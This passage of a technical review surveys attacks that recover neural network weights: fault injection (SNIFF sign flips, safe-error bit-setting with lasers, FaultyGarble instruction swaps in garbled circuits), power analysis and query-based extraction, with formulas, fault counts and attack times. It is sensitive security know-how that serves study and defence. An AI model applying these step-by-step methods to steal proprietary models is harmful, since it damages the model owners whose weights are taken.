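Many devices would not show a probability to 16 digits. Rounding affects small products most. Suppose I = 0.1, w = 0.05 and the correct probability is 0.5. The product is 0.005, and reversing its sign lowers the probability to 0.4975. The result depends on how many decimals the attacker sees:

| Decimals shown | Correct output | Faulty output | Calculated weight |
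|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.5000 | 0.4975 | 0.05 |

When the device rounds its output to two decimals, the fault causes no visible change, even though it occurred as planned. Repeating the same run doesn't help, because the device rounds the same number the same way each time.

The attacker can estimate the weight more accurately by choosing an image that gives a large feature I and a starting probability near 0.5. The formula divides by 2I, so a larger feature reduces the effect of rounding. With I = 2 and the same weight, the faulty probability is 0.450, and rounding it to two decimals gives an estimate of 0.0502. A small error δ in the probability z changes the logarithm of the odds by about δ / (z(1 − z)), which is 4δ when z is 0.5 but about 100δ when z is 0.99. A displayed value of 0.99 can stand for anything from 0.985 to 0.995, and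 the odds against the class differ by a factor of three between these two ends. If the device displays 1.00, the formula divides by zero.

Breier and colleagues found that, in all their networks, a copy with weights correct to the second decimal place had the same test accuracy as the original. Rounding to two or three decimals makes the attack more laborious, but an attacker who chooses images with large features could still get a useful model.

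### What the fault adds

The attacker in this setting knows the features and sees the probabilities, so it is worth calculating how much they could learn without any fault. The softmax divides every exp(yⱼ) by the same sum, which cancels when one probability is divided by another. For two classes j and k,

ln(zⱼ/zₖ) = yⱼ − yₖ = (bⱼ − bₖ) + I₁(w₁ⱼ − w₁ₖ) + … + Iₙ(wₙⱼ − wₙₖ)

This is a linear equation. The attacker knows the left side and all the features, and the unknowns are n differences between weights and one difference between biases. With n + 1 inputs whose equations are independent, the attacker can solve for all the unknowns. Each run returns the probabilities of all the classes, so the same n + 1 inputs also work for every other pair of classes. For ResNet-50 this takes 2,049 ordinary runs.

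These differences already determine the function of the layer. The attacker can set all the weights and the bias of one class to 0 and give the other classes their differences from it. The copy then produces the same probabilities as the original for every input. The two attacks compare as follows for a last layer with ten classes:

| Network | Features | Faults for the weights in *SNIFF* | Ordinary runs for a functional copy |
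|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 1,024 | 10,240 | 1,025 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 20,480 | 2,049 |
| AlexNet | 9,216 | 92,160 | 9,217 |
| VGG-16 | 25,088 | 250,880 | 25,089 |

Ordinary queries can reveal the difference between two classes' weights, but not the weights themselves. Suppose a layer has one feature, I, and two classes. The first class has a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, and the second has a weight of 0.2 and a bias of 0. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is 0.4 for I = 1 and 1.0 for I = 3. It rises by 0.6 while the feature rises by 2, so the weights differ by 0.3 and the biases by 0.1. Weights of 0.3 and 0 fit these results, and so do 0.5 and 0.2, or 5.3 and 5, because adding the same number to both weights changes both logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

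A fault can distinguish them. If it reverses the sign of the first product when I = 1, the first logit falls from 0.6 to −0.4 and the logarithm of the ratio falls from 0.4 to −0.6. Dividing the drop of 1.0 by 2I gives the true weight, 0.5. This works because the fault changes only the first class's logit. If it reversed the sign of the feature before both classes used it, both logits would change, and the attacker would again learn only the difference between the weights.

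The faults therefore add one number per feature, the common offset of its weights, and one for the biases. An attacker who has already solved the linear equations would need only one fault per feature, because the other weights follow from the differences. For ResNet-50, this reduces the number of faults from 20,490 to 2,049, including those for the biases.

The offset is of little use to a thief because it has no effect on any prediction. With plain gradient descent, it does not reflect the training data either. Training usually adjusts each weight in proportion to I × (zⱼ − tⱼ), where tⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The zⱼ add up to 1, and so do the tⱼ, so the adjustments to one feature's weights add up to 0 across the classes, and the average of those weights stays where the random starting values put it. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights a little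 at each step, only moves the average towards 0. Some other training methods do change the average, but the softmax still cancels it.

Breier and colleagues want exact weights because an attacker may use the copy to look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Such inputs often lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small error in the copy matters. This is a good argument against a rough copy, but it doesn't favour faults over the linear equations, whose solution has the same boundaries as the original, apart from rounding errors.

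Faults do have some practical advantages. Similar images have similar features, so the equations are nearly dependent, and rounding errors in the probabilities can cause large errors in the solution. The attacker would need many more than n + 1 images to average out the rounding errors, whereas a fault measures each weight separately. The formula also needs the probability of only one class. If a device reports only the winning class and its probability, the attacker can't form the ratios, but can still use the formula with images where the same class wins with and without the fault.

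### Other outputs and later work

The fault is unnecessary if the device returns logits instead of probabilities. Each logit is then a linear equation in the weights and bias of one class, so the same n + 1 ordinary runs are enough to recover every weight, including the offset.

The formula needs probabilities, so it cannot be used if the device returns only the winning class, as is common on small chips. Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) describe argmax, which picks the class with the largest logit, as a commonly adopted lightweight replacement for softmax. An attacker without faults can still map the boundaries between classes by searching for inputs at which the winning class changes. For a last layer with known features, these boundaries determine the weight differences up to one common factor, since multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change the winner.

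In the master's thesis *Exploring fault injection attacks against embedded neural networks*, Ren (2024) tried to reconstruct the weights of small networks from changes in accuracy, which doesn't require access to probabilities. Ren simulated faults that force a bit of a weight to 0 and concluded that an attacker can obtain some information this way. Accuracy is a coarser measure than a probability because many changes to a weight do not alter any predicted class.

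Breier and colleagues published a journal version of *SNIFF* in 2021. In a talk, Dumont (2022) listed it as the only method for reverse engineering a model with fault injection, and said it was limited to the last layer and required knowing all the earlier parameters. The 2020 paper had left the deeper layers to future work. In those layers, the attacker does not know the features, so the logarithm in the formula would give only the product of an unknown feature and an unknown weight. Hector and colleagues later used a different method, the safe-error attack, which relies on whether a fault changes the output at all.

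## Can faults reveal the weights of every layer?

In simulations, faults can reveal the weights of every layer. On a real chip, the best attack so far recovered most of the top bits in a network with about 600 weights. *SNIFF* could not reach the hidden layers because the attacker doesn't know their activations. A later attack by Hector and colleagues doesn't need the activations, because it only checks whether a fault changes the output at all. In *FaultyGarble* (2024), Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues get around the problem by choosing an input that makes all the activations 0.

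### Learning from a correct answer

The safe-error attack comes from cryptography, where it defeated an obvious protection against differential fault analysis, which is to have the device check each result and withhold the wrong ones. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, pointed out that an attacker still learns whether the result was correct, and that this alone can reveal key bits.

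In the simplest example, a bit-set fault, the attacker forces one bit of the key to 1 during an encryption. If the bit was 0, the device uses the wrong key and returns either a wrong ciphertext or an error message. If the bit was already 1, the fault changes nothing and the device returns the correct ciphertext. The result therefore reveals the bit, and the attacker can repeat this for every bit to recover the whole key.

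Yen, Kim and colleagues (2001), in *A Countermeasure Against One Physical Cryptanalysis May Benefit Another Attack*, found a version of the attack that works with any random error in the calculation, whereas Yen and Joye had to hit a particular place in memory at a particular time. Some devices performed a useless multiplication whenever a key bit was 0, so that their power consumption looked the same for both bit values. An error in that multiplication doesn't change the result, so a correct result after a fault showed that the bit was 0.

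Like differential fault analysis, the safe-error attack compares a correct output with a faulty one, but it uses only whether they differ. One fault therefore reveals at most one bit, while one faulty RSA signature can reveal the whole key. But the attacker needs no equation linking the error to the secret, which makes the method attractive for hidden layers, where such an equation would contain too many unknowns.

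### Testing one bit of a weight

Suppose a microcontroller stores the weight 5 as the 8-bit integer 00000101. If a fault sets the top bit to 1 while the chip reads the weight, the chip calculates with 10000101, which is −123. The neuron's sum falls by 128 times the weight's input. If the network's output changes, the top bit must have been 0. If the weight was −123, the top bit was already 1 and the output stays the same.

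An unchanged output only suggests that the bit was 1, because errors in a neural network often don't reach the output. The input to the weight may be 0, a ReLU may replace both the correct and the faulty sum with 0, or rounding may remove the difference. In a cipher, by contrast, every key bit affects the whole output, so a wrong key almost never gives the right ciphertext. An attacker on a neural network therefore has to try the same bit with other inputs. One change proves that the bit was 0, and the more inputs leave the output unchanged, the more likely it is that the bit was 1.

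Hector and colleagues simulated this attack on two networks. One has three fully connected layers with 109,184 weights and classifies handwritten digits. The other has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with 89,440 weights, and classifies the colour images in CIFAR-10. The simulation reproduced the arithmetic of a microcontroller software library in which weights, activations and outputs are all 8-bit integers. The device reports each class's score as a whole number from 0 to 127.

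This rounding makes the attack harder. Many simulations store the weights in 8 bits but calculate in floating point, where even a tiny error shows up in the output. Hector and colleagues found that the attack easily recovers most of the bits in this setup, but they consider the setup unrealistic for small chips.

### Why uncertain predictions leak more

Inputs reveal far more bits when the network is uncertain about their class, meaning that it gives at least two classes a score above 0. When it is certain, it gives one class the full score of 127 and all the others 0. For the digit network, inputs it was uncertain about revealed 8,438 bits on average, and inputs it was certain about revealed 131. For the convolutional network, the averages were 55,388 and 1,656. Every input that left a network uncertain revealed some bits, but nearly half of the inputs the digit network was certain about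 revealed none.

The softmax explains much of this. As with *SNIFF*, rounding hides more when a probability is close to 1. To change a score by one step, the logit of a class must move by about 0.03 at a probability of 0.5, but by about 0.6 at 0.99. A fault in one weight among many thousands usually changes the logit only slightly, so it is visible only if no class had a probability close to 1.

The attacker therefore needs inputs that confuse the network, but they don't have to look like real data. Random noise was enough for the digit network, which gave uncertain predictions on about 90% of random inputs. The convolutional network assigned almost all random images to the same class with full certainty, so Hector and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly keeps the best candidates, combines them and adds small random changes. It started from random images and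 looked for those whose scores were spread over several classes. It needed only the network's outputs, so the attacker didn't need any training data.

### Filling in the ones

Even perfect inputs can confirm only the bits that are 0. With 5,000 crafted inputs, the test identified 47.05% of the bits in the convolutional network, which is close to the maximum if about half the bits are 0.

Hector and colleagues inferred many of the remaining bits from their positions. Setting a higher bit to 1 changes a weight more than setting a lower one. If setting a low bit changes the output but setting a higher one doesn't, the higher bit was probably 1 already. The weight 125, for example, is 01111101. Faults can reveal the two zeros, at the top and in the second-lowest position. Setting any of the five bits between them never changes the output, so the attacker concludes that they are ones and knows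 seven of the eight bits.

This rule raised the share of recovered bits from 47.05% to 80.1%. It can fail because setting the top bit of a signed integer lowers the weight, while setting any other bit raises it. If a ReLU already outputs 0, a further fall in the sum doesn't change its output, but a small rise may. With 150 inputs for the convolutional network and 300 for the digit network, less than 1% of the inferred bits were wrong.

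The top bits matter most to the attacker. Together, the faults and the rule recovered 80% of them in the convolutional network with 150 crafted inputs. Reaching 90% took about 1,500 inputs, and further inputs added little.

### From bits to a working copy

Knowing most of the top bits does not give a usable network. When Hector and colleagues filled in the recovered bits and chose the rest at random, their copy of the convolutional network classified only 26.02% of the test images correctly. They therefore trained the copy, which they call a substitute model, on 8% of the original training data, using the recovered bits to restrict its weights. The method comes from DeepSteal, an earlier attack that used rowhammer.

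The known bits of a weight give a range for its value. If the top two bits are both 0, for example, the stored integer lies between 0 and 63. Training then minimises the sum of two terms:

classification error + λ × distance of the weights from the middle of their ranges

The number λ sets the strength of the second term. After each pass through the data, the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge. Weights with all eight bits known stay fixed, and weights with no known bits train freely.

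The results for the convolutional network depended strongly on the share of top bits:

| Top bits recovered | Accuracy of the copy | Same prediction as the original | Original's accuracy on images altered to fool the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.55% | 44.66% | 34.84% |
| 70% | 54.59% | 61.10% | 12.99% |
| 80% | 69.36% | 77.00% | 5.55% |
| 90% | 75.27% | 85.58% | 1.83% |

The best copy comes within about four percentage points of the original network's 79.4% accuracy. The copy of the digit network reached 92.93%, against 94.94% for the original. The copies still disagree with the originals on 14% of the colour pictures and 4% of the digits.

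The last column weakens the case for exact weights. Breier and colleagues wanted an exact copy because it would help an attacker find adversarial examples. Here, images altered to fool an inexact copy reduced the original's accuracy to 1.83%, only slightly above the 0.42% that an attacker could reach with full access to the original.

The paper does not report the accuracy of a network trained normally on the same 8% of the data, without any faults, so it is hard to tell how much of the copy's accuracy comes from the recovered bits. With only 60% of the top bits, the copy of the digit network reached 64.50% accuracy. Ordinary training on 4,800 digit images would probably do better, so a poor recovery may even hinder training.

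### The laser test and the time it takes

Hector and colleagues also tried the attack on a real microcontroller, using a laser to set bits while the chip read its weights. The network had two fully connected layers with about 600 weights and recognised digits from compressed images. With 15 crafted inputs, they recovered 90% of the top bits, and the faults were perfectly repeatable. The program sent the laser a signal when each weight was about to load. If a device gives no such signal, the attacker would have to work out the timing from something else, such as the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions.

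The attack needs one run of the network, with one fault, for every bit and every input:

time = number of inputs × number of bits × time per run

In the laser test each run took 0.15 seconds. Testing all eight bits of 600 weights with 15 inputs therefore took 15 × 4,800 × 0.15 = 10,800 seconds, or three hours. The same formula gives much longer times for the convolutional network with 89,440 weights:

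| Bits tested per weight | Inputs | Faults | Time at 0.15 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top bit only | 150 | 13 million | 23 days |
| Top bit only | 1,500 | 134 million | 233 days |
| All eight | 150 | 107 million | 186 days |
| All eight | 1,500 | 1.07 billion | 5.1 years |

The 90% recovery in the simulation relied partly on the rule that infers ones from lower bits, so an attacker who tests only the top bits may recover fewer of them in 233 days. The attacker can stop testing a bit as soon as the output changes, but this saves time only on the zeros, since the ones never cause a change. The attacker could also split the tests across several devices and lasers.

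A run time of 0.15 seconds is optimistic for the same chip. The small network needs about 600 multiplications per run, while the convolutional one needs about 12 million because it applies each filter at many positions. Optimised code and a faster processor would make up some of the difference.

Convolution causes another difficulty, which the laser test did not cover. In the simulation, a faulty weight stayed faulty for the whole run. A laser pulse on Flash memory corrupts only a single read, and a chip may read a first-layer weight again for each of the 1,024 positions in the image. The attacker would then have to fault every read or accept a much smaller effect on the output. Fully connected layers avoid this difficulty because the chip uses each of their weights only once per run.

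### Computing on hidden values

*FaultyGarble* instead attacks a network whose owner already uses cryptography to keep the weights secret. A garbled circuit lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. In *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025), for example, a server holds the weights of a small network and a client holds the input. The client should learn the prediction but nothing else about the weights, and the server should learn nothing about the input.

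The server first writes the whole network as a circuit of simple logic gates, such as AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. For every wire, the server picks two random strings, called labels, one for 0 and the other for 1. For a gate such as AND, it also makes a small encrypted table. A client who has one label for each of the gate's two inputs can decrypt only one entry, which contains the label for the correct output.

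The server sends the tables and the labels for its weights. The client obtains the labels for its own input through oblivious transfer, so the server does not learn which labels the client received and the client does not see the others. The client then works through the circuit gate by gate, holding one label for every wire without knowing whether it means 0 or 1. The server provides the information needed to translate labels back into bits only for the final outputs.

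The weights enter the circuit only as labels, so reading the device's memory does not help the client. Using a fault to change a label does not help either, because the client would need the other valid label and does not know it. Hashemi and colleagues therefore use faults to change the operation rather than the data.

### Making the computation output its weights

The networks in *FaultyGarble* have no biases, and the values that pass between their layers are 0 or 1. Multiplying a weight by such a value takes one AND instruction. The client sets the whole input to 0, so without biases every activation is also 0. The client knows this even though labels hide the values.

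For a weight of 5, the normal operation gives

00000101 AND 00000000 = 00000000

and the output contains no trace of the weight. If a fault makes the processor execute XOR instead of AND, the result is

00000101 XOR 00000000 = 00000101

All the other products in the neuron are still 0, so the sum is the weight itself. In the last layer, the device decodes this sum and returns it as the prediction. The client knows in advance that the correct output is 0, so a single faulty run is enough, as in Lenstra's version of the RSA attack.

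A weight in a hidden layer still has to pass through the later layers, and a ReLU would replace a negative weight with 0. In the garbled program, the ReLU multiplies its input by 1 minus the sign bit, and the sign bit is 1 for negative numbers. Another fault turns this subtraction into a logical OR, so the result is always 1 and the ReLU passes negative values on unchanged.

The later layers multiply the exposed weight by their own weights. The client works backwards from the last layer, so it already knows these weights and can divide them out. If the exposed weight is 5 and the next weight on the path to the output is 3, the device returns 15, and dividing by 3 gives 5. If the known weight is 0, the client needs another path. Biham and Shamir's attack on Triple DES also worked backwards from the last stage.

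### Counting the faults

Each run exposes one weight, so the number of runs equals the number of weights at any network depth. Recovering a weight in the last layer takes one fault. In a two-layer network, recovering a weight in the first layer takes two faults, one to expose it and one to get it past the ReLU. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output has 100,352 weights in its first layer and 128 in its last, so the attack needs 2 × 100,352 + 128 = 200,832 faults. Doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the number of faults.

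Depth adds to the cost, although the paper says at one point that the complexity depends only on the number of weights. That holds for the runs. For the faults, its formula is

faults = ℓ(ℓ − 1) × (p − pₗ) + pₗ

where ℓ is the number of layers, p the number of weights, and pₗ the number of weights in the last layer. A hidden weight thus takes two faults in a network with two layers, six with three layers and 90 with ten. The paper's own results for three-layer networks use three faults per hidden weight where the formula gives six. The formula may overestimate the cost, but a deeper network needs more faults per weight in either case.

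For comparison, the best query attack that Hashemi and colleagues cite needed about 3 million runs to extract the same network of 100,480 weights, even without garbled circuits protecting it. An earlier attack on secure inference needed only one run per weight and no physical faults, but it worked on protocols that assume the client follows the rules.

### What the hardware experiment showed

The researchers first simulated the attack on a small network with two hidden layers of five neurons, running on a simple processor that evaluates garbled circuits. They set one weight in the last layer to 1 and changed the AND gate to an XOR gate. The output label changed from the label for 0 to the label for 1. In another simulation, they gave a hidden neuron a sum of −5, and the altered ReLU passed it on instead of outputting 0.

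They then put the same processor on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured, and used a laser to flip the one bit that distinguishes AND from XOR in the last layer. Every attempt succeeded. Extra outputs they had added to the design confirmed that the bit had flipped, that the result matched the expected faulty value, and that the next instruction ran correctly. The faults were transient, and the network worked as before afterwards.

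The laser test is good evidence that a laser can change a chosen instruction without disturbing the rest of the program, but it does not demonstrate the extraction of a whole network. It covered only the last layer, and the researchers attempted only single-bit faults. Changing the subtraction in the ReLU to an OR requires flipping three bits at once, which they simulated but did not do with the laser.

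The attack may depend on how a particular processor implements the garbling. A client who runs the evaluation on an ordinary computer could compute XOR instead of AND by editing the program, without any laser, so designers of garbled circuits have to account for such clients. In a standard scheme, each gate has its own pair of random output labels, and a label produced by the wrong operation should match neither. The next table would then not decrypt properly, and the client would end up with a meaningless result. In the simulation, the faulty instruction did give a valid label, but Hashemi and colleagues do not prove that this would happen in garbling schemes in general, and they name two schemes in which a fault makes the later labels invalid.

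### A sealed device that follows a protocol

Among attacks on neural networks, *FaultyGarble* comes closest to the setting Boneh and colleagues described in 1997. Their attacker held a sealed smartcard that ran a public procedure using a secret, and could choose the messages and see the answers. In the identification schemes, the attacker also took part in the protocol as the verifier. In *FaultyGarble*, the attacker is the client, who supplies the input, holds the device that evaluates the circuit, and knows every step of the computation but not the weights.

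A garbled circuit works on bits and whole numbers, so the faulty result is exact and the client can read the weight directly from it. An ordinary network that returns rounded probabilities gives only an estimate of the weight.

Protocols with garbled circuits often use a check called cut-and-choose to catch a server that builds a false circuit. The server prepares many garbled copies of the same circuit. The client opens some of them to see whether they are correct, then evaluates the rest and takes the majority result. This check doesn't protect the server from a client that injects faults. In *FaultyGarble*, the client opens the copies honestly, injects a fault into just one of the remaining copies, and reads the weight from its output.

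### What each attacker must know and control

| | Safe-error attack | *FaultyGarble* |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Architecture, 8% of the training data, position of the weights in memory | Architecture, layout of the processor, order of the instructions |
| Fault | Sets one chosen bit of a weight to 1 | Replaces one operation with another |
| What the attacker reads | Whether any score changes | The value of the output |
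| Cost for about 100,000 weights | 134 million faults for the top bits of 89,440 weights | About 200,000 faults for 100,480 weights in two layers |
| Result | Approximate copy | Exact weights, according to the simulation |
| Tested with a laser | All the weights of a small network | One changed operation in the last layer |

Both attackers need physical access and precise timing. To find the right spot, they also need either another device of the same type or detailed knowledge of the chip. The safe-error attacker can learn the memory layout without the network's program, by writing known data to a second microcontroller and reading it back. Both attackers start out knowing the number, type and size of the network's layers, which in practice an attacker may first have to find out by other means.

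The safe-error attack needs less information from the output, since a change of one step in any score is enough. This also makes it easy to disrupt by adding a little randomness to the scores, which breaks the comparison. *FaultyGarble* needs far fewer faults but relies on an input that makes all the activations 0. The paper leaves out biases for simplicity, but secret biases would make the activations in deeper layers unknown again.

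### Work since 2024

Few researchers have followed up either attack on neural networks. In *Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, Potluri and Koushanfar (2024) classified only 7% of the work on copying networks through hardware as fault injection, compared with 54% that used side channels such as power consumption. Breier and colleagues' 2026 overview of fault attacks still cites only one work on recovering weights.

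*BarkBeetle* (2025) uses faults to steal a different kind of model, the decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of simple comparisons. It tries to recover both the tree's structure and the numbers in it, which earlier fault attacks had not attempted.

Attacks without faults have advanced more quickly. In 2023, Hector and colleagues reported that exact extraction through queries had not gone beyond a two-layer network of 100,000 weights. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Deep*, extended this type of attack to deeper networks, and Duan and Tang (2026), in *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, credit them with the first successful extraction of networks with eight layers.

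Dishonest clients have also extracted weights from secure inference without a laser. Some protocols for transformers, the type of network used in language models, save time by showing the client intermediate values in a shuffled order. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes how a client can put the values from different runs in the same order and calculate the weights from them. The attack recovered the weights of two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, except for the order of the rows and columns.

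## Is a neural network enough like a cipher?

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this comparison. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argued that copying a network through its inputs and outputs is a cryptanalytic problem in disguise. An attacker on a cipher chooses messages and works out the key, and an attacker on a network chooses inputs and works out the weights. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand this, and nobody designs networks to withstand it, so Carlini and colleagues expected networks to be vulnerable. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, found that a standard attack on ciphers works poorly on networks of realistic depth. Both can be right, because they studied different methods. For fault analysis, the answer depends on the properties that make it work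 on cryptography:

| | Cipher or RSA signature | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, same output | Yes, unless the method adds randomness | Usually on small chips, not always on GPUs |
| Arithmetic | Exact | Rounded |
| Effect of a small error | Spreads over the whole output | Often disappears |
| Size of the secret | 128 bits for a common AES key | About 176 million bits for ResNet-18, an image network, in a 16-bit format |
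| Test for a guess | Public key, or a message with its ciphertext | Comparing predictions |
| Precision the attacker needs | Every bit | Often only the leading digits |

### Repeatable runs and exact numbers

Differential fault analysis treats any difference between two outputs as the effect of the fault. This was safe on the microcontroller that Hector and colleagues attacked, where results were repeatable. On a GPU, which performs many additions at once, the order of the additions can vary, and this can change a floating-point result. For example, the 16-bit format FP16 can represent only even integers from 2,048 to 4,096, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, while adding the two ones together first gives 2,050. Such differences are usually tiny compared with the result, but they can hide a small fault.

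Rounding can also remove an error entirely. Between 8 and 16, FP16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.008. If a neuron's running sum has reached 9, adding a product of 0.003 leaves it at 9, and so does adding −0.003. The sign flip that *SNIFF* relies on would then have no effect. RSA arithmetic is exact, so an error of 1 changes the result however large the other numbers are. Networks with 8-bit weights also add up their products exactly, but the chip rounds the total at the end of each layer.

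### How a fault disappears

Engineers call a fault masked when it leaves the output unchanged. This can happen when a ReLU outputs 0 with and without the fault, as in the safe-error attack. It can also happen in max pooling, which many image networks use to shrink the picture by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values. If these are 5, 2, 1 and 0, a fault that turns the 2 into a 4 has no effect. Even an error that reaches the logits may not change the reported answer. If two classes have logits of 4 and 2.5 and the fault raises the lower one to 3.5, a device that reports only the winning class gives the same result.

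In a cipher, an error in the data cannot disappear. Decryption has to recover the message, so every encryption step must be reversible, and two different intermediate values can never become the same. AES also spreads the error to all sixteen bytes within two rounds. But a classifier has to discard information, since it reduces thousands of pixels to one label.

Qaiss and colleagues measured this by running copies of a network with slightly wrong weights and counting the intermediate values that differed from the original's. ReLU and batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations, lowered the share of wrong values. Convolutions and max pooling raised it, because each of their outputs depends on several inputs. Pooling can therefore hide one isolated fault but is less likely to hide many small errors at once. When the researchers changed a single weight by the smallest possible step,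 over 80% of the running sums were the same as without the change after only a few more additions.

The effect of a fault also depends on its location. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes flipping single random bits in six quantised image networks. The damage came mostly from flips in the small groups of numbers that these networks keep in high precision. A random flip in the 8-bit weights, which make up most of the secret, would usually give an attacker a weaker signal.

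Masking hinders the attacker, and spreading doesn't always help. A fault in an early AES round reaches every byte in a pattern too complicated to use, so attackers target the last few rounds. An error in the last layer of a network changes one logit by an easily calculated amount, which is why the *SNIFF* formula is so simple.

### A large secret without a public key

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, or 176 million bits at 16 bits each. A device that reports ten probabilities as 32-bit numbers outputs at most 320 bits per run. If the weights could have any values, an attacker would need at least 550,000 runs to determine them all, with or without faults. If the device reports only which of ten classes it chose, the minimum is about 53 million runs. A single AES ciphertext has 128 bits, as many as the key, so this limit hardly matters for ciphers.

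Checking a guess is also harder without a public key. Someone attacking a neural network can compare the copy with the device on as many inputs as they like, but a mismatch does not show which weight is wrong, and the low bits may be wrong even if every answer matches. Some mistakes are still easy to find. The attack of Qaiss and colleagues sometimes returned all the weights of one class in the last layer with the wrong sign. The copy then did badly on that class, so a few labelled pictures were enough to find and reverse the mistake.

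### What power analysis runs into

Power analysis is an established attack on ciphers that involves no faults. It works because a chip's power consumption depends slightly on the bits it processes. The attacker records the consumption during many runs with known inputs, producing a trace for each run. For every possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how many bits change in the neuron's running sum in each run, and keeps the value whose predictions best fit the traces. Once they have this weight, they can look for the next and work through the network layer by layer. The limit of 320 bits per run doesn't apply, because a trace also reflects the intermediate results.

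Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, used this kind of method to read weights from a microcontroller to within 0.01. Qaiss and colleagues asked whether it could recover complete trained networks. They simulated an ideal attacker whose traces contain exactly the right number of changed bits and no noise. The attack on a network counted as successful if the copy was as accurate as the original:

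| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 (the first round) | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | 200,000 were not enough |

ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth and depends little on the number of weights. The comparison with AES overstates the difference, because the AES figure covers a single layer and the first layer of the small network was also easy to recover. But an attacker can get the whole AES key from the first round, whereas a network has new secret weights to recover in every layer.

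The difficulty arises partly because data become less varied in deeper layers. A classifier reduces many different pictures to a few classes, so its later layers produce fewer distinct values, many of them 0. When a weight is multiplied by only a few different inputs, several candidate values for it can give the same predictions. Real pictures worked much better than random noise, probably because they produce more varied values in the deep layers.

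The other reason is rounding, which often makes two neighbouring FP16 weights give the same running sum. Rounding in the multiplication alone caused this for about 25% of inputs. The share was about 50% at the second weight of a sum and approached 100% at the end of long sums, because the total had become much larger than each new product. Even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover all the weights of the eight-layer network exactly.

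These results assume an ideal attacker. Qaiss and colleagues also added noise at a level they estimated from earlier measurements on an edge GPU. With that noise, they used 12.24 million traces from another trained network to recover 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second's.

### Which of these problems apply to faults

Fault attacks can reduce the need for varied data. Power analysis needs it because the attacker uses statistics to tell candidate values for a weight apart. *SNIFF* needs only one suitable input because its formula gives the weight directly. The safe-error attack still needs varied data because it relies on many inputs. Neither fault attack can recover a weight whose input is always 0. Qaiss and colleagues found many such weights in the second-to-last layer of VGG-11, but these weights don't affect the predictions.

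Power analysis requires telling neighbouring weights apart, which rounding makes difficult. An attacker who injects faults can choose an error large enough to survive rounding, such as a reversed sign or a flipped top bit. But setting a weight's lowest bit moves it by only a single step, the kind of change that rounding hides. Faults are therefore better suited to finding a weight's leading digits than its exact value. Integer networks should be easier targets because their sums stay exact until the end of the layer. Qaiss and colleagues suspect the same for power analysis but left it to future work.

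In power analysis, a wrong weight also gives the attacker wrong inputs for later layers. The safe-error attack avoids this because it tests every bit separately. Depth still matters, since an error in an early layer has to pass through all the later layers to affect the output. The deepest network that Hector and colleagues attacked had four layers, so it isn't clear whether the number of faults would grow as steeply with depth as the number of traces. Measurement noise matters less because the attacker reads digital outputs, but a fault that misses its target causes similar trouble.

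### When an approximate copy is enough

A cipher key with one wrong bit is useless, but a network with slightly wrong weights behaves almost like the original. In the eight-layer network, 5,000 traces gave a copy with the same accuracy, while 150,000 were too few for an exact copy. An attacker can often do without the digits that rounding hides, which is a good reply to the objection that networks hide too much for fault analysis. Hector and colleagues already relied on this when they built working copies mostly from the top bits of the weights and a little training data. Incomplete copies are useful too. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers that the attack had recovered and retrained the others. The more layers they kept, the less training data they needed.

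Other methods also become easier if the attacker will accept a similar model, which can be trained on the device's outputs without a laser. Fault analysis is most distinctive when the attacker wants nearly exact weights, but a method without faults can recover those too.

### Extracting weights from queries alone

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the change in the output is proportional to the change in the input. The slope changes only at critical points, where the input to some neuron's ReLU is exactly 0. Carlini and colleagues search for these points and measure how the slope changes there.

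Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 3 and −1, and the rest of the network multiplies its output by 2. At the neuron's critical point, the attacker runs the network with the first input raised by 0.01 and again with it lowered by 0.01, adds the two outputs, and subtracts twice the output at the critical point. The other neurons' contributions cancel because they change by equal and opposite amounts. The neuron at its critical point is on in one direction and off in the other, so the result is 2 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.06.

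Repeating this with the second input gives 0.02, so the first weight is three times as large in magnitude. If the attacker moves both inputs together, the result is 0.04. It would be 0.08 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs differ. The factor of 2 remains unknown, but it doesn't matter, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. The attacker can use further queries to find out on which side of the critical point the neuron is active. Once they know a layer, they can calculate its output and repeat the procedure on the next. Like differential fault analysis, the method uses differences between outputs, but these differences come from small changes to the input instead of a fault.

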